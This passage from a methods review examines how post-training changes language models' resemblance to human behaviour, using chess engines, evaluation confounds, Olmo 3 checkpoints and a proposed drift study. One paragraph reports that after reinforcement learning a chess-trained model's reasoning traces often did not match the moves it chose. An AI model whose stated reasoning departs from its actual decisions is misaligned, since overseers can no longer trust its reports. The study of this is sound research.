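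Looking only at people's mistakes is limited because a checkpoint that almost always finds the best move can't match many of them. Researchers could instead compare an engine and a model of human play that are equally strong. Shoresh and Loewenstein (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2025) paired a version of Maia rated 1900 with a similarly strong network from Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. Against a third engine, Maia scored 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35, counting a draw as half a point.

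When the two players disagreed about a move, another network chose which one to follow. Its input included the position but not their suggested moves, and it was trained only on game results. The team scored 0.54, so the network had apparently learned which positions suited each player. The players were similarly strong overall but had different strengths and weaknesses.

### Comparing whole distributions of moves

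Move-matching accuracy also ignores how much people vary. Suppose a player chooses move A in 60% of similar positions and move B in the other 40%. A model that always chooses A matches 60% of the player's moves, while a model that reproduces the player's 60/40 split exactly matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, therefore compare whole distributions of moves. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the player's distribution, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, it is

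½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, the model that always chooses A scores about 0.24, and the model that varies its choices as the player does scores 0.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past, such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Adding search to the adapted models reduced their average move-matching accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but also reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.101 (lower is a closer match). Two sets of games by the same player differed by only 0.046 on average.

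The closer match is hard to interpret. The researchers compressed each move, with the board before and after it, into a point on a map, and compared how many points fell into each of the map's 225 squares. A model could match these totals while choosing the wrong move in most positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that the search may have smoothed the distribution without making the play more like the player's.

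The argument for comparing distributions is still sound, particularly because post-training can make a model's answers less varied. Negative log-likelihood is a more direct way to compare distributions.

### Changes in human play

The human standard can also change. Players now prepare and train with engines, so an unchanged engine could match today's professionals better than those of ten years ago. Researchers should therefore compare all checkpoints with games from the same period, and preferably also with games from before strong engines were available.

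Carlson compared professional Go games from 2014–15, mostly before AlphaGo's matches against leading players, with games from 2025. He started with a network that imitates human players and measured how much an engine's evaluations improved its predictions. Adding the evaluations reduced the negative log-likelihood by 1.8% for the earlier professionals and 2.2% for the later ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The evaluations made almost no difference for amateurs.

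This suggests that professionals agreed with engines partly through their own calculation, even before they could learn from engines. But it doesn't show that professional play stayed the same. The imitating network already accounts for the year of a professional game, so it may have captured new openings and habits before the engine's evaluations were added.

Engines played some of the games recorded as human. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules made up between 76% and 98% of the data for players rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Using those games as the human standard would have made engines look far more humanlike than they are.

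### Reinforcement learning after human games

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues describe a chess experiment that resembles the training of language models much more closely than AlphaGo Zero does. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning on chess puzzles, with reasoning traces made up of possible sequences of moves. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the model only if it found every move of the solution.

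The researchers first tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model's existing preferences. In that case, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to some power α. If α is 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The order of the moves can't change. This rule described the models' behaviour only moderately well, and the best value of α varied considerably between positions.

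On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

This adds to the evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than reinforce a model's most likely answers. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates entirely new moves, since a move with a probability of a few percent still turns up in some attempts, as the film quotation did in Clay and colleagues' experiment.

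Shen and colleagues didn't compare the models with people after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the models' play became less humanlike. The pretraining games came from players of widely varying strength, so raising the probability of a rare correct move may have made a model play less like an average player and more like a grandmaster.

Chess also makes it easy to check whether a reasoning trace agrees with the move that follows. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model to name only the best move led to the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning, its reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to similar performance,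 and the reasoning remained consistent with the moves. The fine-tuning data may therefore affect whether a trace is good evidence of a model's strategy after reinforcement learning.

### What carries over to language models

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero show that a system can develop human concepts and agree with experts on many moves without training on any human examples. The game itself makes some ideas useful to any good player. The same may be true of mathematics and coding, where a problem often has only a few good solutions. So if a language model resembles people after reinforcement learning, the resemblance does not necessarily come from human text.

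But AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so it could hardly have become less humanlike, whereas a language model starts from an imitation of human text that reinforcement learning can either preserve or weaken. Shen and colleagues note that starting a language model from nothing isn't yet practical, because it has so many possible outputs that random ones would almost never earn a reward. We therefore can't use AlphaGo Zero's 49% to estimate how far reinforcement learning would move a model that had already learned to imitate people.

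The original AlphaGo would be a better guide if researchers measured how well its network predicted human moves before and after reinforcement learning. They could run the same test on the publicly available models from the July 2026 study. Shen and colleagues already scored these models during pretraining on human games kept out of training. Scoring them on the same games just before and just after reinforcement learning, separately for each rating level and for good and bad moves, would show whether the models had become less like human players in general or only less like weaker players.

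## What can make two checkpoints look different

Two checkpoints of a language model may need differently written prompts to do the same task, whereas a chess network receives a board position at every stage of training. The checkpoints may also differ in accuracy, in confidence, and in whether they write out their reasoning. Any of these differences can change a similarity score even if the model still solves problems the same way.

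### Prompt format

A base model continues a document, while later checkpoints have usually learned to answer inside a chat template, a fixed layout whose special markers separate the user's words from the model's. If researchers give both checkpoints plain text, the later one has to answer outside the format it learned. If they give both the template, the base model has to process markers that may never have appeared in its training.

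The template itself changes how a model behaves, so two checkpoints can look different even when each gets its usual format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) ran five instruction-tuned models with and without their templates. The template halved a measure of how much Llama 3 8B's continuations of one set of short stories differed in meaning, from 0.38 to 0.19. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" also reduced variety, so removing only the special markers doesn't eliminate the effect.

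Shapira and colleagues separated the effect of format from that of training by also comparing models in the same format. When each model had its usual format, base models won 9.7 comparisons for every one they lost. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Format therefore can't explain why base models predicted people better in repeated games, although it may have inflated the main result. These ratios don't show how much the typical gap between the models shrank.

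Binz and colleagues found that chat templates lowered the behavioural fit of post-trained models, most of all in the Qwen3 family. They used no template for their main results because the models did best that way. Comparing base models in plain text with post-trained models in their templates would have shown an even larger drop in fit.

Plain text can also be unfair to the later checkpoint. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model scored 75.4 on a set of decision tasks in its chat format and 61.2 in plain text. Researchers should therefore test both checkpoints in both formats and report all four results.

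Researchers should also check how much probability each checkpoint gives to the allowed answers. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured ending from their prompts, the total probability base models gave to answers such as "accept" and "reject" fell from about 90% to below 10%. Rescaling such small probabilities to add up to 1 gives unreliable predictions, so the team required the allowed answers to have an average total probability of at least 80%.

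### Whether a base model's output is an attempt to answer

Even in a suitable format, a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers often overlook this. Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is right, and a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model could therefore write "C" and then explain why C is wrong, and a program that reads only the "C" would record a reasoning error.

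Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had a valid conclusion, as in "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," The other gave "Sam made dinner" as the second premise, which doesn't imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed both prompts by copying whichever half of the first sentence the second premise hadn't repeated, which produces a valid conclusion in the first case and a fallacy in the second.

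People commit the same fallacy, so a base model could appear to share a human error just by copying. If post-training then taught the model to work out what logically follows, the error would disappear and the model would seem less humanlike, although it had never reasoned as people do on these problems.

The experiment didn't include post-trained models, so it doesn't show that they avoid the copying habit. The argument also matters more for error consistency and strategy classification than for behavioural fit. The first two assume that the output is an attempt to solve the problem, while behavioural fit only requires the model to predict what a person did.

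Solved examples in the prompt can make a base model more likely to attempt the task. Chan and colleagues warn that the model may imitate superficial features of the examples, such as how often each answer appears. Researchers can check for this by changing the mix of answers in the examples. They can also include very easy questions in the test, since a checkpoint that fails those probably isn't attempting the task.

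### Determinism

Post-training often leads a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer. Part of the reason lies in the objective of reinforcement learning, which usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal policy under this objective is

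π\*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β)

Here π₀(*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives to output *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward for that output, and β is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the ideal policy would produce only the outputs with the highest reward.

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, and a base model also gives A a probability of 0.70. The odds of A are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the formula multiplies these odds by exp(1/β). With a β of 0.48, the odds rise to about 19, a probability of 0.95. With a β of 0.1, the probability would be above 0.9999.

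*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings, including a weak KL penalty, tend to produce an ideal policy with a single peak. A model can therefore lose variety even when training works as intended. Actual training may never reach the ideal policy, though. In Clay and colleagues' film quotation experiment, for example, the smaller model failed to learn a rewarded output because it rarely produced it.

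The average negative log-likelihood of people's choices in the example is

base model: −(0.70 ln 0.70 + 0.30 ln 0.30) ≈ 0.61

later model: −(0.70 ln 0.95 + 0.30 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.93

The later model does worse than guessing, which would score 0.69, although both models correctly favour A. Its only error is that it is too certain, which rescaling can correct. Its log odds are 2.94, compared with 0.85 for people. Dividing 2.94 by about 3.5 brings the probability back to 0.70 and the score back to 0.61. This is equivalent to sampling the answer at a temperature of 3.5.

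Real models can need corrections of this size. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B needed a temperature of 3.3 for its confidence to match its accuracy on questions about latitude. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, instruction-tuned Gemma models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 6.0, while their base versions weren't overconfident. But Qwen3.5-4B's base version was overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and its tuned version by less than one.

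The chat template seems to cause only a small part of this overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. Tuning widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, and adding the template widened it by another 2.7.

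Binz and colleagues checked whether determinism explains the loss of behavioural fit. They calculated how often participants chose the option to which each model gave the highest probability. If post-training only made the models more deterministic, their top option would stay the same, and so would this accuracy. In the example above, both models would correctly predict 70% of people's choices. But the post-trained models were less accurate than their base models, so determinism can't be the only cause.

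This is a good argument, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from determinism. The check covered only experiments in which people chose among a few options. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. If post-training changed the model's first choice on a few questions and made it far too certain on all the others, most of the loss would still come from determinism.

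The formula suggests why both could happen at once. Suppose that on a second question only 30% of people choose A, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.30. If A again earns the reward, the same training raises its probability to about 0.78. The model now favours the option that most people don't choose. No temperature can correct this, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes which option is more likely. A high temperature can only bring the probability of A down towards 0.5.

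*Narrative Flattening* (2026) found both kinds of change in stories written by OLMo models. Each stage of post-training made the stories less varied. The base model wrote more conflict and surprise than human authors, while the final model wrote less and was further from them than the base model.

A better control is to fit a temperature for each checkpoint on some participants and then compare the checkpoints on others. Any difference that remains can't come from a uniform increase in certainty. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) fitted temperatures to students' answers to exam questions, but scored the models on those same answers, so the scores are a best case. Instruction-tuned models tended to do slightly better than base models, the reverse of the result in Psych-201. The tuned models may have done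 better simply because they knew more of the correct answers.

### Accuracy

A more accurate checkpoint can score lower on error consistency because it has fewer errors to share with people. On other measures, greater accuracy can make a checkpoint look more humanlike, because people often answer correctly too.

Suppose 70% of students answer a four-option question correctly, 24% choose a tempting wrong answer, and 3% choose each of the other two. Guessing gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, and a perfect prediction gives 0.80. A model that gives 0.70 to the correct answer and 0.10 to each wrong one scores 0.94. It gets about three-quarters of the possible improvement over guessing without any information about which wrong answer tempts students.

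Säuberli and colleagues compared 18 instruction-tuned models with a baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. The questions came from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. Only a few very large models beat the baseline, and only on one set of English questions. The models could mostly pick the right answers but not predict which wrong answers students would choose.

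Researchers can apply the same baseline to each checkpoint. If the fit improves between checkpoints but the advantage over the baseline doesn't, the improvement probably comes from higher accuracy. To measure error consistency, they still need questions at a difficulty where both checkpoints make enough mistakes.

### Permission to write a reasoning trace

A checkpoint trained to reason in writing may do badly if it has to answer immediately. But if it writes a reasoning trace while the base model answers directly, the two differ in both training and opportunity to reason. Researchers should test both checkpoints with and without a trace, using solved examples to show the base model what a trace looks like.

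The effect of letting a model reason is hard to predict. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how the way a source is presented influences four models, with reasoning switched on and off in the same weights. With reasoning on or off, misleading numbers influenced the models about as much as plausible ones did. But reasoning made some presentations more influential in two Claude models and less influential in Qwen3 32B. In *OmniSimulator* (2026), reasoning brought little or no consistent improvement in how well Qwen3 models simulated people's behaviour. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with other models from the same series on questions about what people believe and intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark and worse in every comparison on another.

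Traces also complicate the calculation of behavioural fit, because a model's answer usually follows from whatever its trace concludes. Suppose a model's traces conclude in favour of A 70% of the time, just as people do, and the model then gives the answer it has reached a probability of 0.99. If researchers score each human response after a single trace, the average negative log-likelihood is about 1.94, which looks terrible. They should first average the probability over *K* traces:

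*p*(answer) ≈ (1/*K*) × Σ *p*(answer | trace *k*)

With many traces, A's probability comes out at about 0.70, and the score falls to 0.61. The model varies as much as people do, but this variation isn't visible in a single trace.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces backtracked more and wrote much longer responses when their traces began with "Okay" or "Alright". A template that supplies the opening words could therefore change how closely trace length follows people's response times. Researchers should use the same opening for both checkpoints, or try several.

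### Sampling settings

At a temperature of zero, a model that gives A a probability of 0.70 and one that gives it 0.95 would both answer A every time, which hides the difference in certainty. At a temperature of 1, the first would answer B six times as often as the second.

Raising the temperature can also make a model look better just by moving its choices closer to an even split. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether models could choose between two actions with prescribed probabilities in a game. At higher temperatures, the average error of one model, Nemotron, fell from 36.7 to 29.8 percentage points, but it still chose the less likely action about 37% of the time instead of the prescribed 17%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that temperature flattens or sharpens a model's existing distribution but can't make low-ranked outputs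 more likely than higher-ranked ones. Some models also began to produce invalid outputs at a temperature of 1.5.

When a task has only a few possible answers, researchers can read the model's probabilities for them instead of sampling, as Shapira and colleagues did. Traces and open answers require sampling, so both checkpoints need the same settings, the same hosting setup, and enough runs to estimate how much their answers vary. The hosting setup matters because a hosting fault can make traces look illegible.

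The order of the options also needs to be controlled. Säuberli and colleagues asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the probabilities to reduce the effect of any preference for a letter or position.

### Published experiments in the training data

Pretraining text includes psychology papers and textbooks, so a model may have read about an experiment before researchers test the model on it. This is a form of contamination, which means that test material appears in the training data. If the text describes how people usually respond, the model may look more humanlike than it would on a new problem. If the text explains the correct answer to a trick question, the model may avoid an error it would otherwise share with people.

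Two checkpoints of one model usually share most of their pretraining data, but contamination may still affect them differently. Post-training may make a memorised answer easier to retrieve, or add new examples of the same problem. Shapira and colleagues note that one-shot games are common in training text and suggest that post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. This could be one reason post-trained models predicted people better in those games than in repeated ones.

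Binz and colleagues keep their test transcripts in a repository that requires permission to access. This makes it harder for the transcripts to end up in training data, but many of the studies have appeared in journals. A model may therefore have learned an experiment's design and average results without being trained on any participant's responses.

The best control for familiarity with published problems is to write new ones with the same structure and give them to new participants. Researchers can then compare how much the results change between checkpoints on the old and new problems. For example, if negative log-likelihood rises by 0.10 on the published problems and by 0.04 on equally difficult new ones, familiarity may account for the extra 0.06. Changing only the names in an old problem may not be enough, since a model could still recognise it.

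### Instruction and reasoning data in pretraining

A base model may already have learned some of what post-training teaches. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that developers often include instructions, or questions with worked reasoning and correct answers, in pretraining data. The difference between such a base model and its post-trained version is then smaller than the full effect of training on such data.

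Mixed pretraining data is unlikely to explain the widening gap between Qwen's base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Chan and colleagues cite an early Qwen model as an example of one trained on such data. If later Qwen models had included more of it in pretraining, the gap should have narrowed, other things being equal.

Pretraining can also change the effect of the same kind of reinforcement learning. Clay and colleagues trained models on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, which carry no information about correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math, which was already strong in mathematics, improved on mathematics tests. The score of an Olmo 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The researchers think the training reinforced whatever each model already tended to do. How reinforcement learning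 changes a model's similarity to people could likewise depend on tendencies from pretraining, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

If a model's training data is public, researchers can find out when instructions and reasoning traces first appear and start the comparison from a checkpoint saved before then. That checkpoint will probably be worse at following the task, so solved examples and very easy questions become more important.

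### Confounds and controls

| Confound | Likely direction of bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Against a checkpoint in an unfamiliar format; a chat template can also lower the later checkpoint's fit | Test both checkpoints in both formats and check the probability of allowed answers |
| Base output that isn't an attempt to answer | Either way: stray text looks unlike human errors, but copying can resemble a human fallacy | Vary the solved examples and include very easy questions |
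| Determinism | Makes the later checkpoint look less humanlike on negative log-likelihood | Fit a temperature on some participants and compare on others |
| Accuracy | Lowers error consistency, but can raise fit where people are mostly right | Adjust difficulty and compare with a baseline that knows only the correct answers |
| Permission to write a trace | Depends on the task; scoring after one trace makes a reasoning model look too certain | Test both checkpoints with and without traces, and average over many traces |
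| Sampling settings | A temperature of zero hides differences in certainty; a high one moves choices towards an even split | Read probabilities directly, or use the same settings and many runs |
| Published experiments in training data | Either way, depending on whether the text gives people's usual answers or the correct ones | Use new problems and new participants |
| Instruction or reasoning data in pretraining | Makes the effect of post-training look smaller | Start from a checkpoint saved before this data appears |

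## Following one model from pretraining through reinforcement learning

Researchers can apply these controls to a whole series of checkpoints from one model, and a few developers now publish such a series.

### Which checkpoints are public

Pythia, a family of open base models from the research group EleutherAI, has checkpoints only from pretraining. AlKhamissi and colleagues used them to track brain alignment, but researchers can't use them to study what post-training does.

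Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers every stage from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then developed three kinds of model from them. The Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

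| Models | Sizes | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 7B, 32B | Throughout pretraining, midtraining and the extension to longer documents |
| Think | 7B, 32B | After supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Instruct | 7B, 32B | After the same three stages |
| RL-Zero | 7B | Seven models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model |

Ai2's download page *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists the seven RL-Zero models: two for mathematics, two for coding, and one each for following precise instructions, general chat and a mixture. Ai2 has also released checkpoints from partway through post-training, according to its *OLMo 3 7B Think* and, for the RL-Zero models, *Olmo 3 post-training*.

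Other groups have added to the series. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* offers 20 checkpoints from a repeat of the supervised stage, most closely spaced at the start, when the model changes fastest. pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models* is a grid of models with about 1 billion parameters. Each starts from one of 15 points in pretraining, between 10.5 and 200 billion tokens, and goes through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a checkpoint every 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Researchers could use the grid to test whether reinforcement learning changes a model less if the model was first trained on more human text.

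Researchers can check whether a result is peculiar to Olmo 3 by repeating the test on its predecessor, OLMo 2. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints for that model, which they describe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several more series, including Tülu 3.

### What neighbouring checkpoints isolate

Neighbouring checkpoints share an architecture and all their earlier training, so any real difference between them comes from the stage in between. But each stage changes both the training method and the data, so comparing checkpoints can't separate the effects of the two.

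In the supervised fine-tuning stage, Olmo 3 7B Think was trained on about 2.27 million examples. Many of the reasoning traces came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had already gone through reinforcement learning, so Olmo could have picked up some effects of reinforcement learning by imitating its traces, and a researcher would then attribute those effects to supervised fine-tuning.

In the preference stage, Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts to train the model to prefer the answers of a large Qwen3 model to those of a very small one. No human raters were involved, so we can learn little about the effect of human preferences from a change during this stage.

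The final stage used about 105,000 prompts. Roughly a fifth were general chat prompts, and another language model scored the answers to those. The cleanest comparison for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone is therefore between the base model and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, although the base model had already been trained on reasoning traces during midtraining.

Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct training from the supervised Think checkpoint, although Ai2's table of models lists the supervised Instruct checkpoint directly after the base model. Comparing the base model with the supervised Instruct checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

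Comparisons within a stage avoid most of these problems. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B Think model for 750 steps of reinforcement learning, released it, and later continued to 2,300 steps on the same dataset. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* similarly adds about 1,850 steps to the 7B model. In both cases, the earlier and later checkpoints differ mainly in the amount of reinforcement learning.

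In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Post-training made the models worse at telling the two apart in their answers, and in the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. He then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Because a small part of the data can matter this much, it is too broad to name supervised fine-tuning as the cause of such a change.

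Comparing Think with Instruct isolates even less. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, presented in various ways. Models trained for mathematical reasoning came much closer to always choosing the highest expected payoff, and usually resembled people slightly less. With Olmo 3 7B, however, Think resembled people slightly more than Instruct did. This difference isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, because both versions had gone through it.

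### How trace length changes during training

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) followed reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about code in Rust, OCaml and PHP, on school mathematics problems, or on common-sense questions, and rewarded only correct final answers. The models included versions of Phi-4, a distilled DeepSeek model and OpenAI's o4-mini. Each run had 100 iterations.

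The traces first grew longer without much gain in accuracy. Accuracy then rose, and the traces peaked in length and then shortened while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did about as well with reasoning switched off as with it on. But once the traces began to shorten, performance on the tasks outside training fell quickly.

Singh and colleagues compare this to a person who masters a skill and no longer has to think about each step. Children do something similar when they stop counting and start remembering sums. The comparison is only an analogy, because the study had no human participants. To test it, researchers could check whether a model's traces shorten earliest on the problems that people first learn to answer from memory.

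The evidence for the pattern itself is also limited. The main curve pools several models and tasks, and the paper lists different models in its methods and results. Singh and colleagues tested the models every 50 steps. If a step is the same as an iteration, each run supplied about three measurements, the fewest that could show a rise and a fall.

Trace length changed differently in other models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces kept growing over thousands of steps. Olmo 3 7B Think's responses became slightly shorter and then slowly lengthened, probably because it had already learned to write long traces in earlier stages. When Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two early base models, one model's responses hardly lengthened, apparently because its midtraining data contained too little reasoning. Perhaps traces shorten only when the training tasks are narrow enough for a model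 to master.

### A cognitive model fitted at every checkpoint

Researchers can also fit a psychological model to each checkpoint and watch its parameters change. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a model of polite speech. In their task, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the speaker chooses among eight remarks, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The probability of a remark *u* is

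*P*(*u*) ∝ exp(α(ω₁*I* + ω₂*S* + ω₃*A*))

Here *I* is how accurately the remark conveys the true rating, *S* is how good it makes the listener feel, and *A* is how well it projects the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The parameter φ is that projected balance, from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only information). The weights ω give the importance of each aim, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

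Murthy and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with every combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. The parameters shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. For example, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout.

In the human data, φ was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind. With one training method, all the models ended near 0.7, and with the other, Qwen ended near 1. This suggests the models projected honesty over kindness more than people do, but the comparison is loose because these models weren't told which goal to pursue.

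Politeness is quite different from problem solving, and the study began with instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't measure the change from a base model. Its method would work equally well with a cognitive model of how people gather evidence or choose between gambles. Because the shifts happened early, it also makes sense to save checkpoints close together at the start of a training stage.

### Designing a study of drift

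A study could give the same 400 items, made up of new reasoning problems and choices between gambles, to fifty novices, fifty experts and then every checkpoint. The researchers would record the people's answers, response times and methods. For each checkpoint, they would calculate behavioural fit, error consistency, the correlation between trace length and human response times, and the shares of different strategies.

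The prompts should match as well. Solved examples in a prompt also teach a model how to format its answers, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 base models with two versions of three solved examples, one with lists and bold type and one without. A study of drift could give both versions to every checkpoint.

Each checkpoint should answer each item many times, because scores vary between runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found that scores typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points on a graduate-level science test, but only 0.25 on a mathematics test. The same small change between training stages could easily be noise on the science test but a real difference on the mathematics test.

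Researchers can put an interval around a change by resampling both people and items and recalculating the noise ceiling each time. This extends the resampling that Klein and colleagues used for error consistency. Resampling only the items would not account for how other participants might have answered.

This interval still describes a single training run. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found that separate reinforcement learning runs from the same model, on the same data, produced different unusual ways of writing. Researchers should therefore repeat the training if they can, at least with a small model.

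The study also needs a control that gets the same amount of further training from the same checkpoint, but without reinforcement learning. The control could imitate correct solutions to the same problems for the same number of updates and a similar number of tokens. Sullivan and Koller give a reason to expect the two models to differ. They prove that imitation limits how far a model's language can move from human language, because it pulls the whole trace towards a fixed set of texts. A reward for correct answers sets no such limit, because it ignores the trace. However, the proof only covers how far the language could move, and the limit for imitation could be very loose.

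The control could be fine-tuned on another model's solutions or on the model's own correct ones. When Ettinger and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning of an Olmo model on another model's answers, its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. A control with such a drop would differ from the reinforcement-learning version in accuracy as well as in training method. Using the model's own correct solutions would avoid this problem, but imitating them is close to reinforcement learning, which also makes successful attempts more likely, so it would be safest to run both controls.

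### An invented example

Suppose that the study produces these results for behavioural fit to novices, as a share of the noise ceiling:

| Checkpoint | Fit | Loss in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Preference training | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The total loss is 0.19, and reinforcement learning accounts for 0.09 of it, or 47%. If the 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.13 for reinforcement learning and −0.01 to 0.05 for preference training, then the loss from reinforcement learning is clearly real, but preference training may have had no effect.

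Suppose also that the control ends at 0.47. Further training on the same problems would have caused a drop of 0.03 without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.09, and for 32% of the total drop.

These shares could change if the stages came in another order. For example, preference training and reinforcement learning may both make a model too certain of its answers, in which case the resulting drop in fit would be attributed to whichever came first. If reinforcement learning had come straight after supervised fine-tuning, it might have lowered the fit from 0.52 to 0.41 by itself, and preference training might then have changed nothing. Reinforcement learning would then account for 0.11 of the 0.19, or 58%, although the final model would fit people as well as it does under the actual order.

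Ettinger and colleagues' accuracy results include a real example of this. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score by 4.8 points when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning, but by only 1.5 points when it followed preference training. Each figure comes from a single run. Earlier stages also affected results in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), where small models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning did worse on hard mathematics problems than models that had supervised fine-tuning first. Extra mathematical text in pretraining narrowed the gap.

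Researchers should therefore report the 0.09 as the effect of reinforcement learning on this preference-trained checkpoint. To learn how much the order of training matters, they could start from the supervised checkpoint and train versions with preference training alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both in each order.

### Telling drift from greater skill

A fall from 0.50 to 0.41 could mean that the model has moved away from human problem solving, or only that it has become better than the novices at solving the problems. The other measures can help determine which explanation is right.

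| Measure | If the model is only more skilled | If the model has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fit, after correcting for certainty | Falls for novices but rises for experts | Falls for both |
| Errors on harder problems | Fall where equally accurate people also fail | Fall on problems such people find easy |
| Trace length | Still follows experts' response times | No longer follows anyone's response times |
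| Choices between gambles | Move towards those of people trained in probability | Show biases that no human group has |
| Strategies | Become more like those of experts | Increasingly fit no human category |

No single row is decisive, partly because a model can fit experts better just by giving more correct answers. The evidence for drift would be strong if several rows pointed to it and the control didn't show the same changes.

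Some patterns would be evidence of neither drift nor skill. One is traces that become harder to read while errors, effort and strategies stay the same. Another is a loss of fit that disappears once researchers estimate a temperature parameter.
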